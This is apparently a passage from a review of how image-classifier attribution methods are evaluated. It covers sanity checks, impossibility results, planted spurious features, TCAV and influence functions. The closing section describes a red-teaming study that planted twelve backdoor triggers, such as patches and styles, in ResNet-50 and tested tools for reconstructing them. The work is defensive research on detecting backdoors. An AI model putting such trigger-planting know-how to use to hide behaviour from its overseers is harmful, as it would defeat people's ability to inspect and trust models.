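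The proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation or the deconvolutional network, because both set negative signals to zero, which isn't a matrix multiplication. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues rely on a 2018 analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which indicates that Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision.

If the upper layers have little influence, the lower layers determine the map, and their filters respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges. Detecting edges takes no training. A single layer can do it by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, setting negative results to zero and adding up the rest. For a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, only the unit at the jump is active. The gradient is −1 at the last dark pixel, 1 at the first bright one and 0 everywhere else, so the map marks the edge even though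 the layer was never trained. Adebayo and colleagues give a similar argument for a 3-by-3 filter. The argument also applies to the plain gradient, so a sharp outline is poor evidence that the network has learned anything, whichever method produced it.

Sixt and colleagues also checked the effect without randomising any weights. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they compared each map for the correct class with a map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that fail and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The problem was easy to overlook because most ImageNet photographs contain one kind of object, and a map that outlines that object looks right whichever class it was computed for.

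The 2018 code had a bug that kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so the original result was too strong. With correct code, randomising the last layer still left the maps unchanged, so the main conclusion still holds. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was the only modified backpropagation method to pass, apart from relevance propagation with the epsilon rule, which is nearly the same as input times gradient.

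### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the researchers who introduced Integrated Gradients, objected in 2018 that the method passes the randomisation test if the maps keep their signs. The signed correlations reported by Adebayo and colleagues support this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the method's rank correlation dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was randomised. The correlations do change, but an engineer looking at an unsigned map still sees the bird.

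Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. Similar maps are then weak evidence of a flaw in the method. They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image contained two ImageNet photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

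This shows that Guided Backpropagation does depend on the network in some way, but not that its maps depend on the upper layers, because the trained and random networks differed in every layer. The evidence is also limited to example maps, with no numerical comparison. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation and may be too weak to separate most methods.

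*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) offers a more technical critique. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation test. But they did clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Some of these researchers helped to develop relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but two of their arguments are hard to dispute.

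Noisy maps get good SSIM scores in this test, where low similarity counts as success. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is 0 and the second factor of the formula shrinks to $c_2/(c_2+v_1+v_2)$. With variances of 0.1 and a $c_2$ of 0.001, that is about 0.005, an excellent score for maps that contain no information. The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, so part of its apparent success may come from the noise.

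A network with random upper layers is only partly random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain water, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the water blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 1, and both get random weights from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the first neuron's contribution is positive, there is only about a 3% chance that the second's is larger. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may hardly affect the class scores, in which case the map shouldn't change much either.

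These arguments explain why a good method may produce somewhat similar maps after the weights are randomised. They don't explain why the maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph should be nearly identical, since the class scores in that test came from an intact network. A method can fail that test and still do well with blurring, because in a photograph of one object, a map that outlines the object marks the pixels that matter, even if it would have outlined the same object for any other class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps represent the information from the image that the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. That would explain why the maps are sharp and why they have exposed some spurious features.

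Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test to try to fix it, in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the result. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of using a similarity measure. A method that always returns noise should fail this second version, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. But since every layer changes at once, this version probably can't detect a method that uses the lower layers and ignores the upper ones.

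### The value of a pass

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, but it is far from sufficient. For example, a program could add up all the weights in a network, use the total to seed a random number generator, and fill the map with random noise. Any change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass the test even though its maps are useless.

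Failing the randomisation test is more informative than passing it, provided the network's answers changed and the photograph contains more than one thing to highlight. If a method's map stays the same when the last layer is randomised, the map can't help an engineer find a bug that reset that layer, which is one of the faults Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later planted. Binder and colleagues accept this use of the test, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change and recommend recording only whether randomisation had an effect.

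Engineers can run the test on their own networks. Testing 50 photographs with the original weights and at 17 stages of randomisation requires 900 maps, which takes about half a minute at the 32 milliseconds per map that Nishankar and colleagues measured for a plain gradient. Computing the map for a different class instead takes even less time and avoids most of the arguments about random networks.

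### A limit on complete and linear methods

Even if a method passed every randomisation test, an engineer would still need to know what its attributions allow them to infer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, one common group of methods allows no inference about one common kind of question.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients, expected gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

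The question is how the score behaves when one feature changes slightly from its present value. For example, does the score depend on the brightness of a watermark, and does it rise or fall as the watermark gets brighter? The theorem also assumes that some of the baselines lie outside this small range of changes, as a black image normally does. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

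A model with one feature shows how the proof works. If the feature's value is 2 and the baseline is 0, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is $f(2) - f(0)$.

| Score as a function of the feature | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\max(0,1-x)$ | 1 | None |
| $x/2$ | 1 | Rises |
| $2x$ up to $x=1$, then $3-x$ | 1 | Falls |
| 1 everywhere | 0 | None |

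The first three models have the same attribution but behave differently near 2, while the first and last behave identically there but have different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any local behaviour and any attribution, a rich enough class of models contains one that has both.

They state the result in terms of two probabilities. Sensitivity is the probability that a rule flags a model that does depend on the feature, and specificity is the probability that it clears a model that doesn't, each taken for the worst model of its kind. For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

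$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity can add up to at most 100% here, which flipping a coin achieves with 50% on each. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% can therefore have a specificity of at most 10%.

The theorem is about the worst case that can be constructed, and a trained network is not that case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small images, changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and a Shapley method were close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, were no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. The plain gradient does reliably show whether the score is sensitive to a small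 enough change.

Engineers usually want to know what would happen if the whole tag disappeared, rather than if one pixel changed slightly. In the one-feature example, the attribution gives exactly this effect, because it is the difference between the score with the feature and the score at the baseline. With several features, the attribution is no longer exact. In the husky example, each patch of snow had a Shapley value of 2, but removing either patch alone changed nothing.

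Direct queries escape the theorem because it limits only what someone can infer from the attribution. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and record the score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the slope of the score never exceeds $L$. A bump of height $\varepsilon$ must then be about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so a random test point in a range of width $\delta$ lands on it with a probability of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. After $n$ random points,

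$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L = 1$, each point has a 40% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output within a range of 0.05, so five points give a sensitivity of 92%. If ten pixels can vary together, the chance per point falls to about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000, and the same sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs.

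Ruling out every possible combination of small changes takes more computation than testing a single edit. Testing the effect of editing the tag out of a horse photograph takes two runs, one before and one after, plus a few more for control patches, but the result applies only to that edit.

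## Deliberately planted faults and which methods detect them

An engineer can test whether a classifier relies on a tag in a photograph by editing the tag out, but must first suspect the tag. Attribution maps are supposed to show the engineer what to suspect. To test whether they do, researchers plant a fault in a classifier and check whether the maps reveal it. In a 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in the training data, the model and the test images, and tried 15 methods on them. A 2022 follow-up examined the harder case where the engineer doesn't know what to look for.

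### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

To plant the spurious feature, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in the training set onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a picture of bamboo forest. When they tested the trained network on these backgrounds without animals, it classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time.

The researchers compared the maps for 190 pictures with two ideal maps, using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means two images look identical. The strict ideal map gives every background pixel the full score and every animal pixel zero. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08. The relaxed ideal map multiplies the strict one by the method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed map, and the researchers concluded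 that the maps identify the spurious background.

The relaxed comparison is too easy, because it mostly tests whether a method's map of the background stays the same when an animal appears in front. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, had the highest relaxed score and one of the two lowest strict scores. This is probably because a variance is an average of squares, which leaves most of the map close to zero. If a VarGrad map averages 0.02 in one window of the background, the first factor of the SSIM formula is about 0.04 in the strict comparison, where the reference map averages 1, and 1 in the relaxed comparison, where the reference map also averages 0.02.

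Another weakness is that neither comparison includes a network without the planted fault. If a network trained on ordinary backgrounds gave similar maps for these pictures, the high scores would not be evidence that the methods had detected the fault.

The strict ideal map may also be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The network can classify images from the background alone, but it may still use the animal, so a map that also marks the bird could be correct. A map that traces the dog's outline is ambiguous too, because the shape of the gap in the bamboo also reveals the dog. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features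 that are responsible for the label from those that influence the network.

### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels on pictures of two similar bird species, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the birds carry no information about them. The researchers then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture with the new positive label. A network that scores well above 50% must be using the artefact. With 200 test pictures, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is less than one in $10^{43}$.

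They trained 100 networks in this way, with five artefacts: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of the attribution $A$ that fell inside the region $R$ where the artefact could appear:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} |A_p|}{\sum_{p} |A_p|}$$

The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, averaging 69%, ahead of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. SHAP's regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map covering the same area would have scored about 40%. As the networks came to depend more on the artefact during training, only SHAP's share for watermarks rose steadily.

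Maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can label a picture negative because the watermark is missing, and a correct map would then mark an empty area. $R$ therefore covers every place where the artefact could appear, even in pictures without it.

The researchers also tested labels that could be partly predicted from the birds. If 80% of the labels keep their original value, Shapley values for an almost perfect network give the artefact at least 70% of the credit. SHAP roughly followed this rule for watermarks. The plain gradient did too, but only on pictures that had a watermark. For the other artefacts, even SHAP did not follow the rule.

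A viewer can notice an artefact even when its share of the attribution is low. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the picture and its pixels have an average attribution of 10, while faint noise elsewhere averages 1. The watermark gets only 34% of the attribution, yet it would be obvious on the map. SSIM measures how a map looks, so it can disagree with the attribution share.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real debugging. The engineer trains a network that must use a known feature, then checks whether the chosen method highlights it. This requires an extra training run, but it tests the method on the engineer's own type of network and images.

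### Wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar pictures

Adebayo and colleagues next flipped the labels of 10% of the training images of birds and dogs. They compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one that had learned it with the right label and one that had learned it with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps would not help an engineer find the wrong labels.

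This is not surprising, because a dog labelled "bird" still has its ears and legs in the same places. The network may also have learned enough from the other images to still call it a dog, in which case a faithful map should hardly change. In a published review, a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference suggested explaining the loss instead of the class score. The loss is the error that training reduces, and it depends on the label. But an engineer could also sort the training images by their loss and inspect the worst ones without using a map.

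For the third fault, the researchers reset the weights in VGG-16 to random values, starting from the top layer. Guided Backpropagation, the deconvolutional network and some versions of relevance propagation again gave nearly the same maps as before the reset. So did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which try to separate the signal in an image from noise before passing it backwards. The researchers left expected gradients out of this test because the method took too much computation.

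To test unfamiliar inputs, they gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothes. For the plain gradient and the digit network, the SSIM was 0.70 but the rank correlation was 0.001, so the maps looked fairly similar although they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Guided Backpropagation had an SSIM of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.51. The SSIM matters more for an engineer who inspects maps by eye, and it suggests that the map may give little warning that the network has never seen clothes.

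The study's list of faults also includes a layer frozen during training and a mismatch in how software prepares the images, but the researchers tested neither.

### What 54 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers. The classifiers distinguished ten dog breeds. Participants saw photographs with the predicted breeds and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and chose a reason for their rating.

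One classifier was sound. Of the others, one had its top layer reset, one was trained on random labels (a much cruder fault than the 10% flip), one was tested on breeds it had never seen, and one was trained on images in which each breed had a particular background, such as blue sky for chihuahuas. People rejected the first three faulty classifiers, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers conclude that people relied on the predictions and not the maps.

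That conclusion fits the classifier with the spurious backgrounds less well. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so its predictions were probably mostly right. Yet most participants said that the map did not highlight what they expected. With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound classifier. These maps seem to have raised suspicion, though some people still recommended the classifier. The Integrated Gradients maps did not help, as the average rating was 3.05 for the faulty classifier and 2.81 for the sound one.

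The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much of the suspicion came from the maps. A reviewer also pointed out that participants could choose only one reason. Anyone who noticed both a wrong breed and an odd map had to leave one out, and a wrong breed is easier to be sure of. The researchers add that people may depend more on maps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

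### A score for reliance on a planted feature

An engineer rarely knows in advance what a network has wrongly learned, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested methods with and without that knowledge. Their three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray ("bone age"), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

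To confirm that a network had learned the feature, they calculated its spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for image $x$, $x^{+}$ the same image with the feature added, and $j$ the class that had the feature in training. The score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

If the network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other classes, and adding the tag changes 180 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class. The study left out networks between these limits, which rely on a feature only sometimes, though such networks may be common in practice.

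The spurious score applies confirmation by intervention to a whole test set. It takes two forward passes per image and works on any classifier, but the engineer must know which feature to add.

### Maps of tagged and untagged images

The researchers compared maps in four ways, all using SSIM.

- The known-feature score compares the faulty network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
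- One false-alarm score compares the sound network's map of a tagged image with the same ideal map. A high score means that the method blames the tag even when the network doesn't use it.
- The other false-alarm score compares the sound and faulty networks' maps of a tagged image. A high score means that the maps do not tell the two networks apart.
- The unknown-feature score compares the two networks' maps of an untagged image. A high score means that an engineer who has only such images gets no sign of the fault.

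| Task and method | Known feature | False alarm (ideal map) | False alarm (faulty network) | Unknown feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bone age** | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| **Knee** | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
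| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| **Dog breeds** | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The known-feature scores are less encouraging when compared with those in the next column. In the dog task, the plain gradient's maps matched the ideal map better for the sound network than for the faulty one. The largest gap in favour of the faulty network is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients in the bone-age task. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it.

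This agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which maps marked a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. An edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Adebayo and colleagues advise using maps to confirm that a network relies on a visible feature the engineer already suspects. But the spurious score measures this reliance directly, and they used it themselves to decide which networks were faulty.

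The maps did worse on blurred backgrounds, with known-feature scores between 0.13 and 0.35. However, the appendix has another table for blur in the bone-age task, with scores from 0.49 to 0.92 under labels that the study doesn't define. If those scores also measure similarity to the ideal map, they contradict the main figures.

### Does the unknown-feature score support the conclusion?

The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal a tag or stripes to an engineer who doesn't already know about them. On their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The three gradient methods have unknown-feature scores between 0.32 and 0.42. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the maps of the sound and faulty networks look quite different even without the tag. Only the Guided Backpropagation scores, at 0.64 to 0.75, fit the conclusion.

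The low scores don't show that the methods work, either. Gradient maps are noisy, and two sound networks trained from different random weights might also have an SSIM of about 0.4. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, so they could have compared the sound ones with each other, but the study doesn't include that comparison. SSIM also measures only how similar the maps look, so it doesn't measure whether the differences would lead anyone to think of a tag. And an engineer with one suspect network has no sound version to compare it with.

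A saliency map can't highlight a planted patch in an image that doesn't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images. When the network misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM didn't reveal the cause. Tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images revealed the patch.

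### TCAV and concepts that someone has to name

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how a class depends on a concept that the engineer chooses, such as "hospital tag".

1. The engineer collects images that show the concept and others that don't.
2. The network processes them, and the engineer records the activations in one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept direction $v$, which points towards the images with the concept.
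4. For each image of the class, the engineer calculates whether the class score $S_c$ would rise if the activations $h$ moved slightly in that direction.

The TCAV score is the share of the images for which it would rise:

$$\text{TCAV}_c = \frac{\text{number of images of class } c \text{ with } \nabla_h S_c \cdot v > 0}{\text{number of images of class } c}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the direction for "tag" is (0.8, 0.6). For four X-rays of the pre-puberty class, the gradients of the class score are (2, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 2). Their dot products with the direction are 1.0, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of these values that are positive, whatever their size, so here it is 0.75. A meaningless direction can get a high score by chance, so Adebayo and colleagues trained each linear classifier 100 times and tested the scores for statistical significance.

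TCAV requires access to the network's layers but no changes to the network. Using it mainly takes human time. For the bone-age task, the researchers used 325 images for each concept, and a radiologist marked the joints and bones used as medical concepts.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps, but it failed to detect blur. When the researchers tested only the medical concepts, the scores of the sound and faulty networks did not differ significantly. An engineer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to suspect a tag, although the result doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

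A related method, ACE, tries to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping the similar ones. In the 2022 study, the segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Influence functions and the training images behind a prediction

Influence functions estimate how the loss on one test image would change if a particular training image counted slightly more in training. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss, the influence of training image $x_i$ on test image $x_t$ is

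$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has a single weight and $H$ is 2. If the gradient is −4 for the training image and 3 for the test image, the influence is $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-4) = 6$. The training image increases the weight, which raises the loss on the test image. A training image with a gradient of 4 has an influence of −6, so it lowers that loss. The engineer ranks the training images by influence and looks at the highest-ranked ones.

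$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so the matrix for a network with 25 million weights has 625 trillion entries. Software avoids writing out the whole matrix, but the calculation is still slow, and the estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and calculated the influences on the linear model. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Even if the rankings are exact for the linear model, they may not hold for the original network, a problem that maps computed directly from the network don't have.

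When the test image had the planted tag, tagged training images moved up the ranking for a faulty network. The engineer still has to choose a tagged test image and notice that the top-ranked training images are tagged too. An engineer who checks only whether those images belong to the right class could be misled. All the tagged images came from one class, so the share of top-ranked images from the right class rose in faulty networks, which made the ranking look more sensible.

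Influence functions seem more useful than maps for finding wrong labels, which the maps could not reveal. In a small trial in the appendix of the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. They had to check 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image, averaged over 50 examples. With 8,600 training images, that is about 950 images, or a little over two and a half hours at ten seconds each. A random search would check about half the set on average. They call the result promising but preliminary.

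### What 200 people noticed, with and without a warning

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

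| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV had an advantage here because its results are labeled with concept names. Someone who knows to watch for tags can look up the score for "tag", but with a map they have to decide whether a bright patch matters.

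The researchers say that no method was effective without a warning, which is true if "effective" means that people rejected the faulty classifier. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 while the sound classifier's stayed at 4, so they may have made people less confident in it. The warning had the drawback of also lowering the sound classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who saw TCAV scores or only the predictions.

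### Finding a feature that nobody has named

The studies agree that the engineer's prior knowledge matters more than the choice among these methods. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already used planted features to show that some methods are more likely than others to wrongly identify a feature as important. The 2022 study added the case in which nobody has said which feature to check.

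A recent test with sound recordings suggests that software could propose candidate shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for concepts that recur in the explanations of a classifier's answers. The researchers planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The system clearly described three of those four, but it described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. The test was small, and finding a tag or a blurred background in images may be harder.

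## Planted triggers and synthesised images

An attribution map can reveal a fault only if the engineer has a photograph containing the feature that triggers it. Feature visualisation works without such a photograph by synthesising an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class. If a network has learned to associate a hospital tag with a class, something like the tag may appear in the image synthesised for that class.

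### From noise to a readable image

The engineer starts with an image of random noise and calculates the gradient of the class score, as for a plain gradient map. The engineer then adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which raises the score, and repeats both steps several hundred times.

Without constraints, the result often still looks like noise, although the network gives it a very high score. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) distinguishes such adversarial features from the ones that people can perceive. To get a readable image $x$, the engineer looks for the highest value of

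$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[f(t(x))\bigr] - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $f$ is the class score or a neuron's activation, $t$ is a small random shift, rotation or change of size, and $R$ is a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, each between 0 and 1, and the score is $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$. The highest score is 3, for the pixels 1, 0, 1 and 1. If $R$ adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, this image has a penalty of 2. A plain white image scores 2 and has no penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first image has the higher score after the penalty, 2.6 compared with 2. With $\lambda = 1$, its score drops to 1, and the white image is higher. The stronger penalty makes the resulting image smoother, but it also hides that a darker second pixel raises the score.

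Random shifts remove patterns that score highly only in one exact position. For example, a filter with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives the pixels 1, 0, 1 and 0 a score of 2. Shifting this pattern by one pixel, to 0, 1, 0 and 1, changes the score to −2, so the average over the two positions is 0.

Other constraints change what the software adjusts. It can treat the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier representation) and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a version called MaCo, which fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real images and adjusts only its phase (where its peaks fall). The software can also adjust the input to an image generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The result contains recognisable objects, but only ones the generator can draw, so its clarity may come more from the generator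 than from the classifier.

Feature visualisation needs access to the network's gradients but no changes to the network. Each step takes about as long as a plain gradient map, which Nishankar and colleagues measured at 32 milliseconds, so an image with 500 steps takes about 16 seconds.

### Twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images help people find faults. They took ResNet-50, a common convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and trained it further until it had learned 12 associations between a trigger and a wrong class. Security researchers call such an association a trojan or backdoor, but here the associations were planted as a test, like the tags and backgrounds in the earlier studies.

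There were four triggers of each kind:

- Patches are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog". The patches worked in 92% to 98% of test photographs.
- Styles change the texture of the whole photograph. A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans became a "ruler". The styles worked in 82% to 100% of cases.
- Natural objects are things that happen to be in the photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada". These triggers worked in only 31% to 43% of cases.

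Half of the patches and styles worked only on photographs of one particular class. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

### Attribution maps of a visible trigger

The first test favoured attribution maps because the trigger was in the picture. Casper and colleagues applied 16 methods to 100 photographs with patches, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same triggers. They correlated each map with an ideal map, which was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and did the same with an edge detector for comparison.

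Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other masking methods were modestly better than it on average. The other ten, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, were not. The test suited occlusion because each photograph contained a single compact trigger. The researchers note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, such as the two patches of snow in the husky example.

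The ranking also depends on the measure. A blog post by one of the researchers, *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, reports the average difference between each map and the ideal one. By this measure, most methods beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion usually lost to a blank map. The post acknowledges that a map can be informative and still lose to a blank one. The patch covers 8% of the photograph, so a blank map has an average error of 0.08. A map that marks the patch perfectly but has a faint value of 0.1 everywhere else has an error of 0.09, even though it correlates perfectly with the ideal map and the patch is easy to see.

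### Naming the trigger from synthesised images

In the second test, people had to identify the trigger without seeing any photograph that contained it. Casper and colleagues compared nine ways of making images for the wrong class.

Four of the methods were versions of feature visualisation. They adjusted either waves or a small "pattern network" that draws the image, to maximise either the class score or the activations of ten neurons in the layer before it. TABOR is a security tool that reconstructs hidden triggers. An adversarial patch is an image optimised to change the network's classification when pasted into many different photographs. Two more methods make such patches with an image generator, one by adjusting its internal activations and the other by retraining it. The last method, SNAFUE, starts from generated patches and searches 265,457 natural image patches for those that produce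 the most similar activations in the classifier.

The researchers made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best met its objective. They showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group saw the images from all nine methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the triggers of each kind.

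| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Waves, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Waves, class score | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Pattern network, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Pattern network, class score | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
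| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The natural objects changed the network's answer least often, yet they were the easiest to identify with a generator or SNAFUE, probably because both methods produce pictures of real-looking objects. No method revealed the styles. TABOR scored highest on them, at 27%, but its images looked essentially like noise, and the researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

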